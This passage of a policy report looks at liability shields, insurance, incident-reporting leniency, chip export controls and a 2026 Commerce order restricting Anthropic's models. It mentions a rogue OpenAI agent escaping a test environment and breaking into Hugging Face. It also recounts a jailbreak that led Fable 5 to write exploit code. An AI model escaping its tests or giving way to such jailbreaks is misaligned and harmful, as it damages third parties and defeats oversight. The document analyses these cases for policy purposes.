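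Section 230 probably doesn't protect AI developers for what their models write, because it covers only information that someone else provided. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote the law, have said they did not mean it to cover generative AI.

### Caps and funds that still pay victims

Congress persuaded American companies to build nuclear power stations by passing the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limited what they would owe after an accident. At first operators bought $60 million of private insurance, and the government promised another $500 million. Congress later replaced most of the government's share with a pool funded by reactor owners. Each site now carries $500 million of private insurance, and if an accident costs more, every reactor owner in the country must contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. If damages exceed that,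 Congress has promised only to consider what to do.

Claims have never reached the cap. After Three Mile Island, the industry's insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. A worse accident could cost many times the cap. In 2016 Japan's government estimated the total cost of the Fukushima accident, including the clean-up, at about $190 billion.

The cap on nuclear operators' liability is a hidden subsidy because operators don't have to insure against the worst accidents. Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell estimated in 1990 that it was worth about $22 million a year for each reactor. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes reworked the calculation in 1998 and got $2.3 million. In 2008 the Congressional Budget Office put it at about $600,000. The highest estimate is more than thirty times the lowest, mainly because nobody knows how likely a very large accident is. Legislators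 who offered AI developers a cap would face the same uncertainty with even less experience.

The Price-Anderson Act made every nuclear reactor owner help pay for an accident at any other owner's reactor. This gave owners another reason to support the industry's own inspections, which also relied on their fear of being punished for one another's failures.

The National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986 went further and set up a fund. Lawsuits over a whooping cough vaccine had driven two of its three American makers out of the market, and the third estimated its potential liability at 200 times its annual sales. Families now claim first from a federal programme, without having to show that the manufacturer was at fault. It has paid about $5 billion to roughly 12,000 claimants. A tax on each dose, set at 75 cents for every disease the dose prevents, funds the programme, so a copy of this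 scheme for AI would include a tax.

In 2011 the Supreme Court ruled that the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act bars claims that a manufacturer should have designed a safer vaccine. Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented, partly because she thought the ruling left nobody to make companies keep up with better designs. A safer whooping cough vaccine replaced the old one for American infants in 1996, but Japan had been using one since 1981. It is impossible to tell from this history whether lawsuits would have brought the change sooner.

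The liability shield for vaccine makers removed one of several checks on them. They still need a licence before they can sell a vaccine, and doctors must report certain injuries after vaccination to the government. An AI developer in the United States needs no licence, so a similar shield would remove one of the few checks it faces.

### When someone else can prevent the harm

Surprisingly, small-aircraft accidents fell after manufacturers gained protection from liability. American manufacturers shipped nearly 18,000 light aircraft in 1978 but fewer than 1,000 in 1994, a decline they blamed on lawsuits over planes that were decades old. Congress responded in 1994 with a law that generally bars claims against the manufacturer once a small plane is 18 years old. Shipments rose to about 2,800 by 2000, though a strong economy helped.

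Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok used the age limit to study safety in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2012). Once a plane turns eighteen, its owner can no longer sue the manufacturer, while the owner of a slightly younger plane of the same kind still can. They estimated that the probability of an accident fell by about 14 percent when the manufacturer's liability ended. Owners and pilots made fewer night flights and took more precautions, apparently because they could no longer count on the manufacturer to pay.

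The result depends on who controls the risk. Unlike a pilot deciding whether to fly at night, Hugging Face's staff had no say in how securely OpenAI ran its tests. The 1994 law reflects this difference by letting people who were not on board sue as before. Manufacturers also lose their protection if they deceived the regulator about the defect. A liability law for AI could make the same exceptions.

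Liability can also cut off supplies that other companies need. In the late 1980s thousands of patients received jaw implants that broke down in their bodies. The manufacturer went bankrupt, so patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a few cents' worth of Teflon for each implant. DuPont and other suppliers then restricted sales to implant makers because they bought too little to be worth the risk. Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* They found that implant patents fell by roughly a third, while the suppliers' own patenting barely changed.

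When a small business builds a medical product on an AI developer's model, the developer is in a position like DuPont's. If it were liable for every customer's product, it might refuse to serve hospitals at all. In 1998, Congress protected suppliers of implant materials from liability if their materials met the buyer's specifications. But unlike a plastic, a model can be trained to refuse dangerous requests, and its developer can monitor customers who use it through the company's servers.

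### Defences for meeting a standard

Since November 2018, an Ohio company that suffers a data breach has had a defence against negligence claims if its security programme "reasonably conforms" to a recognised standard, such as NIST's cybersecurity framework. Several other states have passed similar laws, though some offer less, such as protection only from punitive damages, which courts add to punish bad conduct. Texas has extended the idea to AI.

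There seems to be no good evidence that these laws have reduced breaches. Most data breach lawsuits settle or fail for other reasons before a court examines the company's security, so the defence is worth less than it appears. Ohio also does not check conformity in advance, so a company judges for itself whether it conforms and has to prove it only if someone sues.

The broad standards suit businesses of different sizes but are a weak condition for protecting a frontier developer from liability. NIST's framework calls for an organisation to manage its risks but doesn't specify how long an outside team must fail to break out of a test environment. Until NIST or another body writes that kind of requirement, an AI law copied from Ohio's would come close to the $1 million document in the table. Legislators could start by offering protection from punitive damages, which would reward a company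 for following a standard and still leave victims their ordinary compensation.

### Leniency for those who report

In December 1974 an airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. A crew from another airline had nearly made the same mistake six weeks earlier, but the warning never reached the pilots who died. The accident helped persuade officials to create NASA's confidential reporting system.

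People who report a violation get leniency only if they do so within 10 days, the violation was inadvertent, and they have had no other violation in the previous five years. The leniency doesn't cover crimes or accidents, and passengers can still sue. NASA has received more than two million reports on these terms. Flying became much safer over the same period, but aircraft, training and air traffic control also improved, so this case doesn't show that the reporting system made flying safer.

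Better evidence comes from price-fixing. In 1993 the US Justice Department guaranteed immunity from prosecution to the first company that confessed to a cartel before an investigation began. Applications for leniency rose from about one a year to more than one a month. The economist Nathan Miller estimated in 2009 that the policy raised the cartel detection rate by 62 percent and lowered the formation rate by 59 percent. His estimates depend on a model of how cartels behave, because nobody can count undiscovered ones.

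The cartel policy combines a clear rule, the threat of severe punishment and a reward for only the first company to confess. Congress also preserved victims' claims. Since 2004, a company that confesses and helps the people it overcharged can limit what it owes them to the actual damage, while other cartel members may owe three times as much.

### Who pays when a model goes rogue

The Trump administration says it prefers lawsuits to new rules. In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent urged Congress not to exempt AI companies from liability. He told the House Financial Services Committee that the best guarantee of safety is for creators to be liable for what they build, according to FedScoop's *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs* (2026). A week later, he said in a television interview that OpenAI's management was responsible for the Hugging Face break-in.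 He also said that the companies "can slow down any time they want to", according to Pringle's *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (2026).

Dario Amodei had asked for a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations between companies, mainly because of antitrust law. Such a waiver would not stop a hospital from suing over a cyberattack, so Bessent was partly answering a request that nobody had made. But the suspicion that developers want legal protection had some basis, since FedScoop also notes that OpenAI had backed an Illinois bill to limit developers' liability for harm.

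The administration's policy depends on existing law covering the harm, which it may not do. The main federal hacking law requires intent, which is hard to attribute to a company whose agent acted unexpectedly. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, explains that it is also unclear whether the developer or the business using the agent should be liable. Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, pointed out that an agent might do something that would be a crime if a person did it, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, expects the policy to lead to disputes over who pays.

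American courts also generally refuse negligence claims for purely financial loss. A company that spends weeks cleaning up after a rogue AI agent may recover little unless the agent damaged its property. Claims over harm to users have had more success. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother's product liability claim proceed against Character.AI, whose chatbot her son had used before his suicide, and the parties later agreed to settle.

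Legislators have proposed changes in both directions.

| Proposal | Effect on developers | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Murphy bill | More liability | They failed to put reasonable limits on a model's hacking skills |
| Trahan's draft on AI harms | More liability | None; they would pay even if they had taken reasonable care |
| SAFE AI Act draft | More liability | A model took unintended action against third parties |
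| Lummis's RISE Act (2025) | Less liability when professionals such as doctors use the model | They publish how the model works and its limits |
| Illinois bill backed by OpenAI | Less liability for the largest harms | They publish safety reports and did not act recklessly |

Senators of both parties have called for civil and criminal liability for both makers and users of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

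Trahan's approach suits rogue agents better because a victim would not have to prove what a careful developer would have done inside a laboratory the victim has never seen. For ordinary products, however, it might lead developers to withdraw from sensitive uses, as DuPont did. Congress could limit that by reserving strict liability for harm to people who are neither the developer's customers nor users of the product, and keeping negligence for everyone else.

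Both bills that reduce liability do so mainly in return for publication. California's SB 53 already requires large developers to publish safety documents, so these terms would give them protection for something they must do anyway.

### Ball's certified shield

Dean Ball, a policy researcher who worked in the Trump White House later that year, proposes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that the government license private bodies to certify AI developers. Joining would be voluntary. Each year, the certifier would check whether a participating developer met a heightened standard of care. If it did, courts would bar tort claims (private suits for injury or damage) over what customers did with the developer's models. Several certifiers would compete, each with its own methods.

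The protection covers only misuse. If a model escaped from a test and defrauded strangers, the developer would still face lawsuits, so the protection would not cover the Hugging Face break-in. A reckless or deceitful developer would lose the protection. The government could also revoke a certifier's licence, which would expose all of that certifier's clients to liability.

Ball compares developers with telephone companies, which aren't liable when a swindler uses the phone. The implant study partly supports him, since suppliers do withdraw when courts hold them responsible for a customer's product. But telephone companies don't screen calls, whereas a developer can see a request for help with a cyberattack and is often the only party able to stop the attack before it starts.

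Competition among certifiers is the larger risk. Developers would have a strong incentive to choose the most lenient one, a problem that also affects auditors whose clients pay them. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against certifiers lowering their standards to compete, chiefly the threat of losing their licence. With only a handful of developers, however, revoking one certifier's licence could remove liability protection from half the industry, so officials may hesitate to do it.

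London's junior stock market, AIM, has run a similar system since 1995. Each company must hire a private adviser, licensed by the exchange, to vouch that it is fit to list. Joseph Gerakos, Mark Lang and Mark Maffett compared AIM companies with those on conventionally regulated exchanges, and found that the AIM companies had lower returns and failed more often. This may be because riskier companies prefer AIM, although the researchers tried to compare similar companies.

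A legislature could reduce the danger of lax certification by requiring certifiers to publish their tests and results and to post a large bond, which they would forfeit for approving a careless developer. A certifier that risks only future fees has much less to lose than the public. Ball allows for the liability protection to weaken or disappear above a set level of harm, such as $500 million in damage. That limit should be compulsory, because a mistaken certificate does the most damage in those cases.

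California legislators considered a similar bill, SB 813, in 2025 but did not pass it that year. Ball regards the arrangement as temporary, suited to a period when government can't keep up with the technology.

### Making developers insure

Liability adds no further deterrent once the damage exceeds what a company is worth. A developer worth $1 trillion loses the same amount in a $2 trillion disaster as in a $10 trillion one. Compulsory insurance can help, because it guarantees victims some money and gives the insurer a reason to check the developer's precautions.

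Insurance also gives people less reason to be careful, because the insurer will pay for their losses. Economists call this moral hazard. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when insurers do enough to outweigh it. Insurers can charge careless customers more, make them bear part of each loss, inspect them and refuse cover. Cristian Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, though it did not fund the study.

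He thinks this approach is most promising for rare disasters that hurt people who are not customers. A chatbot that gives bad answers already loses business, but nobody cancels a subscription because of a disaster that hasn't happened yet. Developers are also racing for market share, and each company gains only part of the benefit from the safety research it pays for. Many of their founders are optimists, and insurers have no reason to share that optimism.

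Trout doesn't expect this to happen without a law. By one account in 2025, OpenAI had bought cover of up to $300 million for its AI risks, about two days of its current revenue. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add standard exclusions for generative AI to ordinary business policies. He recommends requiring developers to insure against catastrophic risks only, with high limits and a specialised insurer, ideally one that the developers own together. The requirement should bar "pure captives", insurers owned by the single company they insure, because the developer would then be checking itself.

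Cyber insurance shows how the plan could fail. Insurers often relied on questionnaires and cut their prices to win customers. When a client suffered a breach, its insurer usually sent lawyers to manage the response. Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods found through interviews that these lawyers often discouraged investigators from writing down what had gone wrong, since plaintiffs might obtain the report. Trout acknowledges such failures but expects a single specialised insurer to avoid at least the price competition.

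Another objection is that nobody can price an accident that has never happened. Insurers covered nuclear plants before any serious accident, but they could inspect a reactor whose design changed slowly. An AI insurer would have to reassess its clients every few months.

A law could combine insurance with a shared pool like the nuclear industry's. If each of five developers had to buy $1 billion of outside cover and promise up to $10 billion more after an accident at any of them, victims could receive up to $51 billion, with $1 billion from the responsible developer's insurance and $50 billion from the pool. Each developer would then have a direct financial interest in the safety of the others' test environments. Congress could cap liability at $51 billion in return, or let victims claim more. Letting them claim more would be wiser, because these companies are already growing without a cap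 and need no encouragement to enter the market.

### Protecting the report without protecting the harm

In October 2026 the White House's Super Intelligence Force threatened developers that were slow to report incidents. In November it advised agencies to limit regulatory liability for AI companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. LeMagIT, a French trade publication, gave a less flattering account on November 16. Its *IA : les États-Unis veulent laisser les modèles jouer en paix* says the task force is encouraging regulators not to crack down on companies whose models carry out cyberattacks.

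The two descriptions imply very different incentives. A company has a reason to report if it gets leniency only for reporting, but leniency it gets either way adds no reason to report and gives it less reason to prevent the attack.

The advice can affect only how federal agencies use their discretion. It doesn't bind California, which is suing OpenAI, or prevent an injured company from going to court. The protection should stop there, as it does in aviation, where a pilot who reports a mistake avoids a fine but the airline still compensates injured passengers. This is also consistent with Bessent's position, since developers would remain liable to the people they harm.

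At a meeting on November 12, the task force also discussed how to let banks, energy firms and emergency services report attacks without fear of legal consequences. The main existing protection for companies that share information about threats, a 2015 law, was due to expire in December (Constantin, 2026, *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*).

Congress has already written the most useful clause into the 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. A report made under that law can't be used as evidence in a lawsuit, and regulators can't base enforcement solely on what it contains. A company therefore has less reason to fear that a frank report will be used against it in court. Its ordinary records remain available to plaintiffs.

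An AI version could read: *No agency may penalise a developer for an unintended event that it reports fully within 72 hours of discovery, unless the developer ignored an earlier warning or failed to keep the required monitoring records. The report is not evidence in any civil case, but the facts may be proved by other means. Nothing in this section limits the claim of an injured person.*

The wording leaves out aviation's five-year rule. Few pilots have two violations in five years, but a developer running thousands of agents will probably have several incidents in one year, and it would stop reporting once it lost its protection. It is better to withdraw leniency when a developer ignores an earlier warning, because that targets a company that reports an escape and then doesn't fix the flaw that allowed it.

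### Credit from the Justice Department

On December 3, 2026, the Justice Department published a nine-page memorandum on how prosecutors will judge how well companies control the AI they develop, deploy or use (Department of Justice, 2026). The memorandum creates no new duties and doesn't require any particular test, record or structure. The department said it would not act as a "general regulator" of AI (Smalley, 2026, *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*).

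Prosecutors will ask what a company's AI has permission to do, which tools track its risks, and how managers learn of incidents and respond. They may give credit to a programme that devotes appropriate resources to managing the risk "even if it fails to prevent misconduct". Detecting a problem in time to fix it and reporting it voluntarily will count strongly in a company's favour. Neither telling a model to "follow the law" nor restricting its permissions will be enough on its own.

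Protection from liability will persuade a company to confess only if it has something to fear. Price-fixers confessed because their executives could go to prison. The memorandum says that unplanned AI behaviour does not by itself create criminal liability, and that prosecutors will look for wilful participation or wilful blindness (deliberately avoiding the truth). That position follows ordinary criminal law, but it makes the offer weak for the incidents that have worried officials most. OpenAI would have gained little by confessing to a break-in that it had not intended and that probably wasn't a crime.

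The guidance still has some force because of wilful blindness. After the break-ins of 2026, no developer can credibly claim that it never imagined its agents might escape. A manager who received warnings and ordered staff not to investigate would run a real legal risk. The guidance could also matter in a fraud case, for example if a company lied to investors about its safety tests.

The credit is based on a wider policy for companies that report their own crimes. Before 2026 the department's Criminal Division promised not to prosecute a company that voluntarily disclosed its misconduct, cooperated fully and repaired the damage, unless the offence was especially serious. The division reported five such decisions in 2025, according to Paul Weiss' *Department of Justice Corporate Enforcement 2025 Year in Review*. In March 2026 the department adopted its first uniform policy for all corporate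 criminal cases except antitrust, The Washington Times (2026) reported. An optometry business in New Jersey became the first healthcare company to avoid charges under it, according to Law360's *DOJ Declines To Charge Optometry Group Under New Policy*. Five decisions in a year is few for a country with millions of companies, but the count doesn't include companies that may have kept better records because of the policy.

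Guidance also may not outlast the officials who issued it. Prosecutors generally have five years to bring charges for a federal crime, so a developer that confessed in December 2026 could face a different attorney general before that time ran out. A signed agreement not to prosecute would protect the developer better than a memorandum. The department could also make the credit more useful by naming two or three practices it will always count, such as independent attempts to break out of a test environment, with the results kept for prosecutors to see.

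## Attaching conditions to chips, data centres and exports

A developer needs chips, a building and a lot of electricity before it can train a model, so a government that controls one of these can set conditions in advance, whereas prosecutors and courts act after something has gone wrong.

### Why hardware is easier to control than software

Governments can control chips more easily than model weights, because chips are physical goods that very few companies can make, while anyone who has a model's weights can copy them across a border in hours. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the chips that train frontier models. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all the most advanced ones, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest patterns. US export rules also cover many chips that foreign factories make with American technology, so the US government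 can block a sale between two other countries.

Data centres are hard to hide, because the largest use as much electricity as a city and analysts can follow their construction in satellite photographs. A developer that loses one supplier also can't quickly replace it, because a new chip factory takes about three years to build and a large grid connection can take longer.

Officials have much less control over chips after delivery. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024. Such a wide range suggests that nobody has reliable figures on where the chips go.

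Export law also has little effect inside the country. An American developer that puts American chips in a Texas data centre needs no export licence. Export rules can affect it only through its foreign customers, foreign employees or overseas sites, which is how the Commerce Department reached Anthropic in June 2026.

| What a developer needs | Legal power | Conditions so far | How officials check |
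|---|---|---|---|
| Chips abroad | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | Licences based on destination and ownership; limits on speed and volume for China | Exporters' records, laboratory tests, some site visits |
| Rented computing abroad | The same act, applied to the chips in the data centre | A licence to serve Chinese companies on a large scale | Data centres' own checks on who owns their customers |
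| Federal land and power | The government's rights as landlord and electricity seller | Security terms ordered in January 2025 and dropped that July; limits on use at peak times | Lease terms and meters |
| Planning permission and grid connection | State, local or national planning and energy law | Energy efficiency; generating one's own power | Inspections and meters |
| Public supercomputers | The access agreement | Publishing the model or the findings | Anyone can look for the publication |

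### The 2025 rule: chips in return for security

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required licences to export advanced chips almost everywhere. Eighteen allies, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, were exempt, according to Export Compliance Daily.

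The rule measured chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in each calculation. Nvidia's H100, a common training chip, has a TPP of about 15,800. Most countries outside the allied group had a quota of 790 million TPP up to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. A single buyer could also obtain up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, that did not count towards the quota.

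No government has come closer than the US did with this rule to making access to chips depend on how well a company protects its models. A data-centre operator could exceed the quotas by becoming a "validated end user". To qualify, it had to meet the security standard that the US government sets for its most sensitive unclassified cloud services, screen its staff and customers, and report regularly on its chips. The rule also restricted exports of the weights of closed models (whose developers keep the weights private) trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

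The exchange was never tested, because the Trump administration announced on May 13, 2025 that it would not enforce any of the rule. Companies would have had to comply with most of it from May 15, 2025, and with the baseline security duties from January 15, 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025).

SIA (2025), the trade association of American chipmakers, had objected that the rule imposed country quotas on mainstream computing products regardless of use, and affected chips already installed around the world. Its members stood to lose sales, but a worldwide quota system was a heavy burden for a rule presented as addressing only the starkest risks. The objection is much weaker against the security terms. A government could drop the quotas and still offer quick licences to any operator that protects its chips and the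 models that run on them.

### What governs chip exports now

The Commerce Department formally withdrew the Diffusion Rule only in November 2026, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). For the eighteen months before that, companies could not be sure which parts still applied, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The November rule also removed the control on model weights.

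Chip sales to China still need a licence, which officials refuse by default for the most powerful chips. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) began judging applications case by case for weaker chips, such as Nvidia's H200, that have a total processing performance below 21,000 and limited memory speed. Shipments of a product to China and Macau can't exceed half of what American customers receive. Sellers must also show that the exports won't make Americans wait longer for chips, and buyers must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. A laboratory in the United States must test the chips before export.

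The November rule added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials saw a high risk that buyers would pass chips on. Companies with an American parent are exempt if the exporter reports the sales.

Remote access had been the largest gap. The Commerce Department advised in 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export, so a Chinese company could legally rent chips in Malaysia that it couldn't buy at home. The Biden administration had tried to narrow the gap in January 2024, when it used its emergency economic powers to propose a rule requiring American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and report any who trained powerful models. It left office without adopting the rule.

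The November rule instead controls the chips inside the data centre. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the data centre will supply more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. That is about 760 H100s. They would need roughly a year to train a model at the EU's threshold for systemic risk and more than ten years to reach California's threshold. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator can't avoid the limit by splitting a customer's computing between them. Shopping and social media recommendation systems are exempt. Data centres that already serve such customers have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence.

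Exporters and data centres do most of the checking, because the rule makes them investigate who owns their customers. Shell companies can defeat these checks. In 2025 the Commerce Department wrote another rule that extended its blacklist to companies owned by firms already on it, then suspended the rule during a trade truce with China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) keeps it suspended until January 10, 2027. Governments can drop a security condition for reasons unrelated to security when they also use it to bargain over trade.

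The bureau is small, and it asked Congress to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million, S&P Global (2026) reported. By July it had gone longer without adding anyone to the blacklist than at any time since 2008. Officials can look in trade figures for signs that the controls are failing, such as a country importing far more chips than its data centres could hold, or a month-old company ordering thousands. Bills in Congress would also require chips to confirm their location. A trusted server would send the chip a signal and time the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply would prove that the chip was nearby.

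All these conditions concern who uses the chips. None requires the user to test a model, protect its weights or report an accident.

### Land, power, planning and public computers

In January 2025 President Biden ordered the Defense and Energy departments to offer sites for AI data centres, with lease terms on securing the site and evaluating the risks of models developed there. Trump revoked the order in July 2025, before those terms had applied to anyone, as also happened with the Diffusion Rule. His replacement order still offers federal land and faster permits, but projects qualify mainly by size, for example by investing at least $500 million. The Energy Department named four sites that month, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee.

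Developers can build data centres on private land, so they will accept safety conditions in a government lease only if the site offers something private land doesn't, most likely an early connection to the grid.

Data centres already face conditions on their electricity supply, all of them about the grid. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned utility, approved 150 megawatts for xAI's Memphis data centre in November 2024, and xAI agreed to cut its use when demand peaked. Texas passed a law in 2025 that makes new users of 75 megawatts or more install equipment that lets the grid disconnect them in an emergency. Officials can use meter readings to verify that a data centre has cut its use or been disconnected.

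Singapore used planning permission well. It stopped approving data centres in 2019 because they used so much power, then held a competition in 2022 for a small amount of new capacity. Applicants had to meet a strict efficiency limit, and four won. Ireland's energy regulator decided in December 2025 that large new data centres must provide enough generation or storage to match their demand.

Governments would find it harder to use planning permission to make a developer test its models. In England, a planning condition must be relevant to planning and to the development itself, and a condition on how a tenant trains software in a lawful building would probably not qualify. Councils also decide applications years before anyone knows what model will be trained in the building. National legislation could create a separate licence for very large data centres, which would give a safety condition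 a proper legal basis.

Public supercomputers give governments very little influence over the leading companies. Britain's Isambard-AI has 5,448 advanced chips, while the largest developers use hundreds of thousands. Free machine time is a subsidy, but attaching conditions to it costs nothing more if the government has already bought the machines. In 2024 the EU gave four start-ups time on its supercomputers and expected them to release their models for non-commercial use or publish their findings. Governments could similarly require universities and small developers that use public machines to share safety tests.

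### How compute thresholds work and why they age

The state disclosure laws, the EU's AI Act and the Diffusion Rule all identify powerful models by the number of calculations used to train them. The count is roughly the number of chips, times their speed, times the share of that speed they achieve in practice, times the length of the training run. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ calculations a second. If 25,000 of them run at 40 percent of that speed, they pass California's threshold of 10²⁶ calculations in about 116 days.

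Before training begins, developers know how much computing power it will use, and officials can compare that figure with a company's chips and electricity bills. Nobody can measure a model's abilities until it exists, so a computing-power threshold is a practical way to decide which companies to look at first.

As hardware improves, more companies cross a fixed threshold. With 100,000 chips that are 2.5 times as fast, the same run takes less than 12 days. Better training methods also make thresholds outdated, because they let equally capable models stay below the line. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2024 that better methods had halved the computing needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months since 2012. If that continues, an ability that took 10²⁶ operations in January 2026 will take about 4 × 10²⁴ in January 2029, less than half the EU's lower threshold.

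Developers also do more of the work outside the main training run, by training a finished model further, letting it compute for longer before it answers, or training a small model on a large one's output. The wording of the law determines how much of this work counts towards the threshold, and companies will favour the reading that keeps them below it.

The Diffusion Rule had a sensible way to keep its limit on exporting model weights from becoming outdated. The limit didn't cover closed models weaker than the best open one, so it would have risen as freely available models improved. Lawmakers could also use computing power only to decide which models need testing, and base further decisions on the results.

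### The order against Anthropic

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Both use the same underlying model. Anthropic considers it better than any other model, and than all but the most skilled people, at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only selected organisations that defend computer networks could use it. According to a person close to the company quoted by Reuters, officials tested Fable 5 beforehand and approved its release (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, Dawn, 2026).

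Amazon researchers then found a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. Fable 5 identified several software flaws for them and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. On June 12, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required a licence before any foreign national anywhere in the world could use either model, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for failing to comply.

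Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It could not check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that applying the same standard across the industry would "essentially halt" new releases.

According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), the Commerce Department usually sends such letters to stop a company from selling to particular foreign buyers, often chip customers in China. Lutnick cited a power over emerging technologies and a regulation on military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. An export expert told Reuters that the department had never used the emerging technologies power. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department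 Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) found it unprecedented to use those grounds against every foreigner in the world. The letter also treated remote use of a model as an export, although the department had advised the opposite three times between 2009 and 2014.

The government and Anthropic disagreed about the danger. In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Lawrence (2026) reports that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the government's concerns. Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor. It later tested eight other models, including a small one of its own and a Chinese one, and all eight could produce the same demonstration. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked for the order to be withdrawn. The government hasn't published its own evaluation.

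### How it ended

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost daily. On June 26, Lutnick let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, writing that the talks had brought "significant progress", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

Lutnick's final letter lists three commitments: to look for and fix security risks, to work with the government on standards for present and future releases, and to report malicious activity. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives more detail. The company will give officials earlier access to its most powerful models and their safeguards, tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks, assign staff and computing power to joint research, and work towards a shared industry standard.

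Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but rejects more harmless programming requests. Anthropic says CAISI's testers agreed that its safeguards were extraordinarily strong. The gift of computing power is unusual. It helps an agency with a small budget, but it makes the agency depend on the company it examines.

According to Spencer Fane, Lutnick kept the power to require a licence again if the situation changed or Anthropic broke its promises. He set no criteria for doing so and promised no notice, hearing or appeal. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, had sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. It dropped the case when access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, so no judge ruled on that argument. Spencer Fane represented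 Legion, so its criticism of the settlement may not be impartial.

In a U.S. House of Representatives letter (2026) of June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans had already asked Lutnick twelve questions, including whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the law sets for emerging technologies, and whether it had first invited Anthropic to fix the problem voluntarily.

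The five senators who wrote in August asked nine questions in their U.S. Senate letter (2026) and wanted an unclassified answer within 30 days. They asked what the standards are for restricting a model, which officials would decide, how a company could contest a decision, and how officials would tell an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable danger. They also asked about cases where officials informally request changes to a model while raising the possibility of export controls. They wanted to know the legal basis for such requests and how the government records them.

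### Judging the June order

The order came three days after the release, partly because fewer agencies reviewed it. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee that the letter had no interagency review and didn't need one, S&P Global reported. An ordinary licence application goes to the State, Defense and Energy departments as well. Kessler denied that a phone call had prompted the order and said it rested on the government's own assessment of the risks.

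The response was out of proportion to the evidence either side has made public. The stated worry was military intelligence in hostile countries, yet the order applied to a Canadian at a legal software company and to engineers in Anthropic's own offices. Officials could have dealt with the reported technique by demanding that Anthropic repair the safeguard within a few days and imposing restrictions only if the repair failed. They may have had better evidence than they published. They also had reason to take the same jailbreak more seriously in Fable 5 than in a weaker model, because only the safeguards prevent the public from using the abilities of Mythos 5.

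The order was also unfair to Anthropic, at least procedurally. If other companies' models could do the same thing, the department should have restricted them too or explained why it didn't. Anthropic was already suing the government over the Pentagon's supply-chain label, so the order invited suspicion about the department's motive. On June 19, with the order still in force, Trump said he didn't regard Anthropic as a security threat and that it had "behaved very responsibly", according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Tells Axios He Doesn’t See Anthropic as US Security Threat* (2026). Companies have little chance to challenge such orders in court, because Congress exempted export decisions from most of the usual rules on judicial review.

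The order worked as pressure. In 18 days Anthropic gave the government more than any developer had publicly promised it before, and its competitors noticed. When Kessler was asked how the government could make the next laboratory cooperate with the voluntary programme, he said companies now knew it had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". But the order produced no public rule. The clearest attempt at a standard came from Anthropic, which is working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a scale that would rate jailbreaks by how much ability they add, how many kinds of attack they help, and how easy they are to use and to find.

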